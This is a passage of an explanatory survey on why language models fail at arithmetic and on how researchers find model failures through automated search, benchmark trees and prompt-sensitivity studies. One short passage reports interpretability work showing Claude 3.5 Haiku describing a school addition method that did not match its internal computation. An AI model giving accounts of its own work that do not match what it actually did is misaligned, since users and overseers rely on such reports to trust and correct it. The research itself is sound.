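| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% (101) | 42.2% (11,901) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% (22) | 27.8% (13,698) |

The prompt forbade calculators and code, but Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the companies' systems used them anyway, so the closed models' scores may be too high.

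GPT-5's quick answers were mostly wrong but not random. They averaged 30.9% on a second measure, which is roughly the share of the 15 digits that are right before the first mistake. Exact answers count as 100%, so the wrong ones must have averaged about 19%, or three correct leading digits. GPT-5 usually got the approximate size of the product right but not the remaining digits.

Newer models do better still. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplication problems, five times each. An update in June 2026 reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including those for the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the nine-digit problem a year earlier, but that result is unreliable. JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit answer in the scoring program, so the program could have marked a correct product wrong.

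In October 2026, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all with reasoning on. They answered all 120 multiplication problems, which went up to 20 digits, correctly, so an error rate above about 2.5% on such problems is unlikely. They made mistakes only when adding numbers of 300 or 1,000 digits. On those 40 sums, GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors, Claude Opus 5.5 four and Gemini 4 Argon 13, nine of them because it ran out of tokens. Mohsenvand called the models through their companies' APIs and mentions no tools.

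So the old failure at multiplying four-digit numbers was not a limit of language models in general, but many of them still fail this way when they have to answer immediately. Theory and the study of models' internals can help explain this failure.

### Why the middle digits are hard

In long multiplication, every digit of one factor meets every digit of the other. Number the digits of the factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. The products that belong in column $k$ of the answer add up to $s_k$, and the carry $r_{k-1}$ comes in from the column to the right:

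$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \text{digit}_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{s_k + r_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

Here are two products worked out this way, 271 × 369 and 272 × 369:

| Column | 271 × 369: $s_k$ | With carry | Digit | 272 × 369: $s_k$ | With carry | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| Tens | 69 | 69 | 9 | 75 | 76 | 6 |
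| Hundreds | 63 | 69 | 9 | 66 | 73 | 3 |
| Thousands | 33 | 39 | 9 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | – | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The answers are 99,999 and 100,368. The changed digit doesn't affect the digit products in the thousands and ten-thousands columns, which still add up to 33 and 6. The answer's digits in both columns still change from 9 to 0 because the carry from the right is larger. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to choose the first digit, 9 or 1, before writing anything about the carries that determine it.

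The first and last digits of a product are usually easier to find than the middle ones. The size of the factors gives the first digit or two, and the last digit needs only one multiplication. But with two four-digit factors, the thousands digit depends on four products of single digits in its own column and, through the carries, on six more from the columns to its right.

Difficulty with carrying also shows up in wrong answers to additions. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. In most errors, the model had either misaligned the two numbers by a few places or carried wrongly next to a column that added up to 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying. These two kinds of error account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

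The two kinds of mistake seem to have different causes. GPT-5, which mostly misaligned the numbers, was more accurate when their digit count was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. This resembles the trouble models have with counting letters. The carrying mistakes look more like the random slips in long puzzles, since a model with the same small chance of error on each close carry would produce much the same pattern.

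### What a single pass can compute

A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions at once, but the layers run one after another. The number of sequential steps for each token is therefore the same whether the numbers being multiplied have three digits or 3,000.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) turned this observation into a theorem. It compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. It proves that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce any single pass of a transformer, provided that the number of bits in the transformer's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The circuit may have more gates for longer texts, but not exponentially more. The problems that such circuits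 can solve form a class called TC⁰. No transformer of this kind can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in one pass at every length, however it is trained.

It is tempting to conclude that multiplication lies outside, because the carries in the table run step by step from right to left. But a circuit doesn't have to wait for them. When it adds two numbers, a carry enters column $k$ exactly when

$$a_j + b_j \ge 10 \text{ for some } j<k, \quad\text{and}\quad a_i + b_i = 9 \text{ for every column } i \text{ between } j \text{ and } k.$$

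In 2,996 + 1,004, the units add up to 10 and the tens and hundreds to 9 each, so the carry from the units reaches the thousands. A circuit can test every possible starting column $j$ for a carry at once, so longer numbers need more gates but no more layers. Multiplication is slightly more complicated because the circuit has to add many rows instead of two, but threshold gates can use counting to reduce those rows to two in a fixed number of stages. Ashok Chandra, Larry Stockmeyer and Uzi Vishkin had shown by 1984 that circuits of this kind can multiply.

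Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem therefore gives no reason why a transformer should fail at multiplication. It doesn't prove that a transformer can multiply either, because it sets only an upper bound, and a problem inside the bound could still be out of reach. *How Numerical Precision Affects Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), by Guhao Feng and colleagues, shows that transformers of fixed depth can multiply if their internal numbers are precise enough and the network grows moderately with the length of the factors. Any one model has a fixed size, so some products will be too long for it to compute in a single pass. Blaming training for a model's failure at four-digit factors therefore requires showing that a network of its size could have succeeded.

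#### Shuffling five cups

One problem that probably does lie outside the bound is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of shuffles, each of which can rearrange all five. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any in the class NC¹, whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input grows. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, but nobody has proved it. With four cups or fewer, a fixed number of layers is enough.

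The order of the shuffles matters, and nobody knows a shortcut like the one for carries. The best parallel method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds, and doubling the list adds one more round. A transformer with several dozen layers might therefore handle quite long lists. The bound concerns lists of every length and doesn't predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

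Writing out steps lets a model do more computation, because each new token starts another pass. For the cups, a model can write down the new order after every shuffle, so each pass needs only the latest order and the next shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows how much this helps for different numbers of steps. A number that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. A number proportional to the input's length is enough for the cups and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

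All these theorems concern an idealised transformer whose parameters can take any values. They can prove that no amount of training would let it do a certain task in a single pass. But researchers have to study trained networks to learn whether training will find parameters that work.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a single addition through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They first trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, built from components called features. Each feature becomes active for a recognisable kind of input, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features contributed to the answer, and checked their findings by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as expected.

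The model added 36 and 59 using parallel routes. One estimated the total at about 92. Another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The last digit narrows the answer to 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to the estimate. The estimate therefore only has to be within five of the true sum.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but nothing they traced matched this. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, by having to predict correct answers. This matters for testers who, like Arkoudas, judge a model largely by its explanations. If the explanation and the calculation have different origins, an explanation, good or bad, is weak evidence about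 the calculation.

Combining an estimate with the exact last digit works well for two-digit sums. For longer products, it would leave the middle digits to guesswork, and models that answer at once do make such mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 16,991 products, with no written steps allowed. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. Accuracy fell as the number of carries rose. When the tens digit was wrong, it and the correct digit were both even or both odd 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors.

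Bolton and colleagues connect this to earlier findings by several teams that networks store a number partly as positions on waves of different lengths. Long waves give the number's rough size, and a wave that repeats every two numbers would record whether it is odd or even. If noise blurred the waves that identify the exact digit but not the shortest one, the model would make just these mistakes. Bolton and colleagues have not looked inside the models to check, but propose doing so next.

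The pattern also varies a great deal between models. It was much weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and absent in models of similar size from Meta and Google, though those two models multiplied so badly that there may have been little pattern to find. Still, we can't assume that what Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for GPT-5, or even for a later Claude.

### Why a small transformer does not learn to multiply

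Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote every number with the units digit first, so that the carries ran in the same direction as the writing. After ordinary training on problems and answers, the network got fewer than 1% of new products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

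They then trained the same two-layer design on examples that at first included all the intermediate results. After each round, they removed a few more of the tokens for these results, until only the problem and the answer were left. The network now got every test product right without writing any steps.

The same design, at the same size, failed or succeeded depending on how the researchers trained it. So in this case the failure cannot have come from a limit on what the design can express, which settles the question the theorems left open.

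In the successful network, Bai and colleagues found that parts of the first layer each attended to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stored information about their product at a position in the text. The second layer collected the stored products needed for the next digit of the answer. They could also read each column's running total, $s_k + r_{k-1}$ in the formula above, from the network's internal values, but much less accurately in the network that had failed.

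The failed network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds digit and the highest, which each depend on many products and carries. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each of which has to reduce its errors a little, and this network seems to have reached a partial solution from which no small step led to the full one.

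To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict each column's running total. It then reached 99% accuracy without seeing worked solutions. This is better evidence than the internal differences alone, because training the network on the running totals removed the failure. But the network is very small and only multiplies. Large models learn from far more varied text, and their quick answers could be poor for other reasons as well.

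Bie and colleagues reach a similar view of addition in commercial models. They note that transformers can represent basic arithmetic exactly, but conclude that models do not learn a reliable method from current training. They had access only to the models' answers, so their conclusion rests on theory and the pattern of errors.

### Written steps and calculators

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect one another. In the school method, each step involves two digits and a carry. The long-range dependence appears only when a network has to produce the answer without laying out these steps. This is compatible with what Bai and colleagues found, since their network had to answer without the steps. It also suggests that arranging the work so that every step is local would help.

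Reasoning models do something like this when they write out their working, and it accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5's 14.2% and its 97.8%. But each written step can still go wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, was asked to multiply 62 by 79. It correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

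A calculator or a short program removes most of the remaining errors. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better at long additions when it could run code. It still made some errors because it occasionally skipped the tool or miscopied its result. Someone who needs correct sums only has to worry about these errors, which have nothing to do with carrying. Results with a tool give no new evidence about whether the network itself can add.

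Mohsenvand took the idea of local steps to its extreme. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, solved only 23 of the 220 sums and products in the comparison with the frontier models. Mohsenvand then trained it to perform one step at a time. At each step, the model receives a picture of three cells of a worksheet, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs the result and, in most procedures, the next operation. An ordinary program writes the result on the sheet and moves on to the next cells. Only 2,446 different views can occur, so Mohsenvand tested them all, and the trained model got every one right. Given that result, a proof in Lean shows that the model will add and multiply numbers of any length without error, provided that the surrounding program is correct. The trained model solved all 220 problems, three more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

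No ordinary test gives such a guarantee. Mohsenvand also proved that a model that can reread its earlier steps, as reasoning models do, can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem. The proof uses artificial models constructed for this purpose, so it does not make a failure by GPT-6.1 Sol any more likely. But 120 correct products are still only a sample, and they cannot rule out a failure on longer problems.

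The small model got a perfect score because it only had to handle two digits and a carry at a time. The program tracked the place, stored every intermediate digit and chose the model's next input. When the untrained version had to do all of this itself, with reasoning switched on, it solved three problems and ran out of tokens on the other 217.

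## Using one model to search for another model's failures

Researchers have studied arithmetic in such detail partly because they already suspected that models were bad at it. Hand-written questions have the same bias, since most target weaknesses that testers had already seen or guessed at. Testers can also write only a limited number of them. A language model can write thousands of questions for a few hundred dollars, including some on subjects that nobody on the team would have thought of. Several teams therefore use one model to search for another's failures.

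### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the searching model the scientist and the model under test the subject. One model can play both roles. The search repeats five steps:

1. The scientist looks at some of the tasks found so far, beginning with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It then proposes a new family of tasks, in the form of a short program with two example tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring rule.
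2. The scientist tries the family on the subject and can revise it up to five times, to fix mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the family with the five most similar ones in the archive and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject makes five attempts, writing out its reasoning each time. A program scores answers that it can check, and GPT-4o judges the rest. A success rate of at least 60% counts as a capability, and consistent failure as a failure mode.
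5. The family joins the archive, and the search starts again.

At the end, software groups the families by topic. The scientist then writes a report on the surprising successes and failures in each group.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new families in 25 groups, ranging from logic puzzles to drafting contracts. The search cost $450, or about 34 cents per family kept. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but got three arithmetic operations in a row wrong. About a fifth of the proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search was not exhausted.

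### Are the machine-made tasks valid?

Lu and colleagues paid people who had used language models to check a sample of the tasks. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scoring agreed fairly well with their judgments of whether GPT-4o had succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would mean that both identified exactly the same successes. The scoring was slightly too generous, and agreement was lower on tasks that participants rated very difficult. Participants had at most two minutes per task, so human error may explain some of the disagreements on the hardest ones.

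Even with a validity rate of 92.2%, invalid tasks can make up a large share of a subject's apparent failures, because subjects tend to fail them. Out of 1,000 tasks, a subject that failed 20% of the valid ones and all of the invalid ones would fail 184 valid tasks and 78 invalid ones, so about 30% of its apparent failures would come from invalid tasks.

One of the published examples may be a case of this. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues present as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions. But a program that followed the steps in order would typically do the same, because the second step changes "dog" to "Dog". Most people would probably have replaced the word anyway, but the instructions don't specify whether capitals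 matter.

The scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong. The automatic judge rejected GPT-4o's correct volume for a truncated cone, $490\pi/3$, and its correct solutions of $2x^2+3x-5=0$, 1 and −2.5.

### Finding weak branches in an existing test

A searcher can look for patterns in an existing test instead of writing new tasks. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of abilities. A language model first describes the ability that each question requires. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Using these lists, it groups the questions into clusters and keeps splitting them until each contains a single question. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

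On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements correctly, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes. The following tree, with invented numbers, shows how an average can hide a weakness like this:

| Branch | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mathematics | 400 | 336 | 84% |
| Algebra | 200 | 184 | 92% |
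| Geometry | 200 | 152 | 76% |
| Geometry: areas and volumes | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Geometry: trigonometry | 80 | 44 | 55% |

Suppose that the tester wants to find every ability on which the model is right less than 70% of the time. Neither the overall score nor the score for geometry would raise any concern, but trigonometry is well below the threshold. To check that this isn't bad luck, EvalTree uses a binomial test. If the model's true accuracy were $t$, the chance of getting at most $c$ of $n$ questions right would be

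$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,t^{\,i}(1-t)^{n-i}.$$

If a model's true accuracy on a branch were at the 70% threshold, the chance of it getting 44 or fewer questions right out of 80 would be about 0.3%, so a score of 44 probably reflects a real weakness. Five right answers out of ten is a lower accuracy, but the chance of scoring that low is 15%, which is too high to rule out luck. EvalTree reports a weak branch only if all its larger sub-branches are weak too. Otherwise it looks further down, so that it doesn't report all of geometry as weak when the problem is only with trigonometry.

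### Weaknesses that appear by chance

A binomial test is reliable for one branch that the tester chose in advance, but a tree can have thousands. Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 70% on each of 1,000 branches, and each branch has 20 questions. At the customary 5% level, a branch counts as weak if the model gets ten or fewer questions right. About 48 branches would count as weak by chance. Even if the true accuracy were 80% on every branch, two or three would look weak. A report that listed only these branches would be convincing, since each would have a plausible name and at least ten wrong answers.

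Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of tests. They suggest allowing for it by choosing a stricter threshold.

A more direct remedy is to test the flagged branches again on new questions. Only two or three of the 48 false discoveries would fail a second time, and the average accuracy across all 48 would return to about 70%. A branch where the model's true accuracy was 40% would fail again 87% of the time. The new questions must not have been used to choose the branches, or the same lucky and unlucky answers would count twice.

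Zeng and colleagues held back part of each benchmark. Accuracy on the held-back questions was generally below the threshold in the branches that EvalTree had flagged, so most of the weaknesses were not due to chance. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on new problems aimed at its weak branches in MATH. Its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as when it trained on the same number of general mathematics problems. If the weak branches had been noise, training on them should have brought no advantage.

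It is also possible to limit the share of false discoveries among the reported ones. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, did this while looking for differences between a model and a modified version of it. One language model read pairs of answers and proposed a difference. Another then scored answers to held-out prompts for how well they fitted the proposal, without knowing which version had written them. With $m$ proposals, the researchers sorted the results from the least to the most likely to be chance, found the largest $k$ for which

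$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05,$$

and kept the first $k$. On average, no more than about 5% of the proposals kept this way should be false. For a model retrained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 proposals survived. For one with only some edited facts, 41 did. The same procedure would work for a list of suspected weaknesses.

A search can also miss real failures. A model that fails a prompt 10% of the time will pass five attempts in a row 59% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore proposes predicting which prompts the model is most likely to fail despite having passed them so far, and testing those further.

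### Faults that a fresh test set repeats

New questions do not help if they have the same fault as the old ones. EvalTree found a branch of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, in which GPT-4 ranked far below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many requests in this branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. The low rank therefore reflected the voters' preferences more than GPT-4's ability, and more votes of the same kind would have confirmed the low rank without correcting for this.

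Saban (2026) seems to have had a similar problem with scoring in *FailureScope*, which groups questions mainly by which models fail them and only slightly by what they are about. Saban started with 18 models' results on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks, and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four frontier models had failed. These formed 25 groups, most of which mixed questions from different benchmarks.

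To test whether the groups were useful, Saban left out one model at a time, formed the groups using the other models, and used a small sample of questions to rank the groups by how often the left-out model failed them. With 50 questions spread across FailureScope's groups, the ranking scored 0.81 for how well it matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Choosing questions at random scored 0.34, and spreading them evenly across the benchmarks scored 0.64. The advantage disappeared with 100 questions, when FailureScope scored 0.74 and the even spread 0.76.

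But some of the failures are hard to believe. At least one frontier model failed 491 of the 500 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, though the same models did well on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions about business governance, while Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, failed 52%. The results for Llama 2 came from a public archive, but Saban ran the frontier models separately. A fault in how Saban's software scored the frontier models' answers is therefore a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge, although Saban does not discuss this possibility.

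The suspect results matter because MBPP and MMLU, which the business questions come from, supply 809 of the 836 questions that all four frontier models failed. A scoring fault could also explain why some groups combine Python exercises with factual questions. Saban attributes these mixed groups to a shared pattern of failure.

Grouping questions by which models fail them can expose such faults too. In a separate test of 363 conversations, Saban found a group of 21 tasks that GPT-5.4 nearly always failed and the other four models always passed. Saban attributes GPT-5.4's failures to the harness.

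#### Naming the cause of a failure

Even when an answer is wrong, the searching model may misidentify the cause. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gave twelve models school mathematics problems in eleven languages and had Claude Sonnet 5 label their mistakes. One label was for noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it, and another was for starting correctly and making an error later. Half of the failures fitted more than one label, so the share assigned to the label for mishandling a detail could be anywhere from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on which label the program checked first.

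Native speakers then reviewed some of the mistakes. They agreed with Claude on whether an answer was right, but their agreement on whether the tested model had dropped a detail was barely above chance, at 0.093 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people judging the same mistakes reached 0.659, so the label was usable. When Claude received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group of reviewers rose to 0.636, so the original prompt had caused more of the disagreement than Claude had.

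Tracing the disagreements also turned up two mistranslated problems. In the English version, each of a character's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", and the correct answer is that 89% of all the animals have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, which makes the correct answer 11%. Every model scored zero on both translations. In 27 of 32 cases, Claude blamed the model for dropping a detail that the translation had left out.

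### Searching around each failure

Automated Capability Discovery looks for new kinds of task. To learn how far a failure extends, a searcher also has to try close variants of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, combine the two. Their system starts with questions from existing benchmarks and keeps a record of which ones led to failures. It then either moves to a topic it has not covered or changes details of an earlier question. To choose which question $v$ to build on, it computes

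$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\text{failures among variants of } v}{\text{variants of } v \text{ tried}} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{\text{variants of } v \text{ tried}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of trials in that part of the search and $\beta$ sets how much to favour questions it has explored little. Suppose that $N$ is 12 and $\beta$ is 1. A question with six failures in ten variants scores 1.10, and one with a single failure in two variants scores 1.61. The system therefore tries the second one next, although its failure rate is lower, because two variants reveal very little.

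The searching model can run Python and search the web to find the correct answer to each question it writes. People who checked a sample judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and found 93.6% of the reference answers correct.

In a comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 got 75% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.2 got 29% wrong, and the number of groups of failures fell from 16 to 5. As with hand-picked failures, we can learn little from these rates about everyday use. Reference answers need to be more accurate when the tested model is better, because errors in them can account for a larger share of its recorded failures. If 6.4% of all the reference answers were wrong and each one produced a false failure, they would account for about 9% of GPT-3.5's failures but 22% of GPT-5.2's.

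Researchers can also train a model to find failures. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a questioner trained to test models that read images. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best untrained method, and covered 11 skills that the other methods had not explored. Its questions became more complex during training, after it had exhausted the tested model's basic weaknesses. This training also rewards ambiguous questions, since they produce failures too, so the results depend heavily on the verifier, which is itself a model that reads images.

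### Blind spots of the searching model

When GPT-4o writes the tasks, attempts them and judges the answers, the same mistake can go unnoticed at every stage. It may also never write a task that tests an ability it lacks. Lu and colleagues repeated their search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject. Claude found more than twice as many new task families as GPT-4o had, 2,873 in 46 groups. They covered most of the same topics and added stranger tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists.

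More variety does not guarantee better tests, however. One of Claude's tasks asked for a cipher that assigns each letter of the alphabet to one of ten colours. GPT-4o mistakenly used animals instead of colours. But even a correct answer would have given several letters the same colour, so nobody could have reliably decoded a message.

The choice of searcher also changes how weak the subject seems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions for Huang and colleagues' system, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong, and its failures fell into 6 groups. When the older Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, Gemini got 56% wrong, and its failures fell into 11 groups. Llama may have been better at finding weaknesses, or it may have written more faulty questions and wrong reference answers. Having people check the failures from both searches would help settle this.

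### Comparison with human-written tests

Huang and colleagues compared the failures their system found with those from the existing benchmarks it started from. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmarks produced 2 groups of failures and the automated search produced 11. For DeepSeek V3.2, the numbers were 4 and 10. When they combined equal numbers of failures from the two sources, only a few groups contained failures from both.

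This shows that automated search can reach topics that the benchmarks miss, but the result was partly inevitable because the system is designed to move away from topics it has already covered. The benchmarks were also designed to measure particular abilities, not to find as many kinds of failure as possible. A fairer comparison would give human testers and a searching model the same subject and budget, which none of these studies did.

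The two approaches have also turned up different failures. ProbeLLM started from academic and coding benchmarks and found that GPT-5.2 had trouble with hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Kelly and colleagues started from complaints on social media and found models miscounting objects in pictures, a failure that a text-only search could not have found.

People still seem better than models at recognising which failures are interesting. Lu and colleagues picked the most surprising examples by hand, and they say the scientist model's selection does not yet match theirs.

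## Failures caused by prompt wording and by scoring

An automated search asks each question in one wording, and a program or another model scores the answer. Some of the failures it finds might have been successes with a different wording or fairer scoring.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's performance when only the wording or format of the request changes. The problem itself and its correct answer stay the same, which sets it apart from tests that change the numbers in a problem. Here is one question in three formats, using templates from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*:

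| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Review the available options and select the one you think is correct. | From the options below, select the response that you believe is correct. | Evaluate the options presented and select the most suitable. |
| Question | Which material conducts electricity best? | Which material conducts electricity best? | Which material conducts electricity best? |
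| Options | A) glass, B) copper, C) rubber, D) wood | 1. glass, 2. copper, 3. rubber, 4. wood | [A] glass, [B] copper, [C] rubber, [D] wood |
| Form of reply | Free | Free | "The answer is [choice]." |

If $A(p)$ is a model's accuracy with prompt $p$ on a fixed set of questions, a common measure of sensitivity is the spread over $n$ equivalent prompts:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i A(p_i) - \min_i A(p_i).$$

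A second measure counts flips, the questions that a model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another. A model can have many flips and no spread if it gets the same number of questions wrong with each prompt, but not the same questions.

### Early findings

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only formatting details of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's Llama 2 13B, was 76. The effect persisted in larger models and with more worked examples. The format could also change which of two models scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or the larger 70B version led by at least 2 points in one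 format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how rewording instructions affects models' performance. They used GPT-3.5 to write more than 200 paraphrases for each task, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. In a task that asks for a word without a certain letter, replacing only the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger version by 46.

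Both teams scored answers strictly. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on 29 of their 39 tasks, and Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model assigned to the permitted answers.

### How scoring can exaggerate sensitivity

Scoring multiple-choice questions by comparing probabilities takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write a reply. The program looks up the probability of each option's label as the next token and takes the most likely label as the model's choice. This goes wrong when the model would have started its reply with something other than a label. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model would answer the third format with "The answer is B". Its most likely first token is "The", perhaps at 97%. If "A" has 1% and "B" has 0.5%, the program records the answer as A and marks the model wrong, even though its written reply would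 have been correct.

Hua and colleagues tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from errors like this. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, always taking the highest-scoring token so that random sampling would not add variation. They scored the replies once with each benchmark's usual rigid method and once with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and the correct answer and judged whether the reply matched in meaning.

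On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rigid scoring put Google's Gemma 2 9B anywhere from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The lowest figure is no better than guessing. With the model judge, Gemma averaged 90% and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper gives the remaining range as 0.17, but a standard deviation that small allows a range of at most about 0.025, so this is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

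The ranking of models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Rigid scoring can also penalise free-form answers. On questions about stories, the program counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the expected answer was "50 years". But a program can work well if it recognises equivalent expressions, as it did on competition mathematics, where rankings were as stable as with the model judge.

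These results cast doubt on some of the early findings. When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the model judge scored the answers. But they did not rescore the tasks that Sclar and Mizrahi had used, so it is unknown how much of those effects came from scoring.

The improvement in rankings was also smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's figure of 0.90 includes three closed models. If these score well above the others, as they did on ARC-Challenge, including them makes the order easier to reproduce.

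### Judges are sensitive to wording too

Using a model judge instead of a rigid scoring program doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often 25 model judges changed their verdict when the instruction was reworded. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct", and the other asked whether it was "accurate". To separate the effect of wording from random variation, they gave each judge both versions twice, then subtracted how often its verdicts agreed on identical prompts from how often they agreed across the two wordings.

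Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 6 percentage points on average for questions of fact and by 18 for rating a summary from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rating 92% of the time when the prompt was identical and 74% when it was reworded. On questions of fact, it gave the same answer 99% and 96% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues had no independent check that each pair of instructions asked for exactly the same judgement, so some of the changes could reflect a difference in meaning.

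Hua and colleagues asked the judge for a yes-or-no comparison with a known answer, which should be easier than a rating. They also kept the judge's instructions fixed within each benchmark, so changes in those instructions cannot explain differences between templates. Three students checked a sample of the answers and mostly agreed with the judge.

Even so, the choice of judge mattered in one case. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across prompt templates was 2 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged them. Self-judging therefore made Gemini look four times as sensitive to the choice of template.

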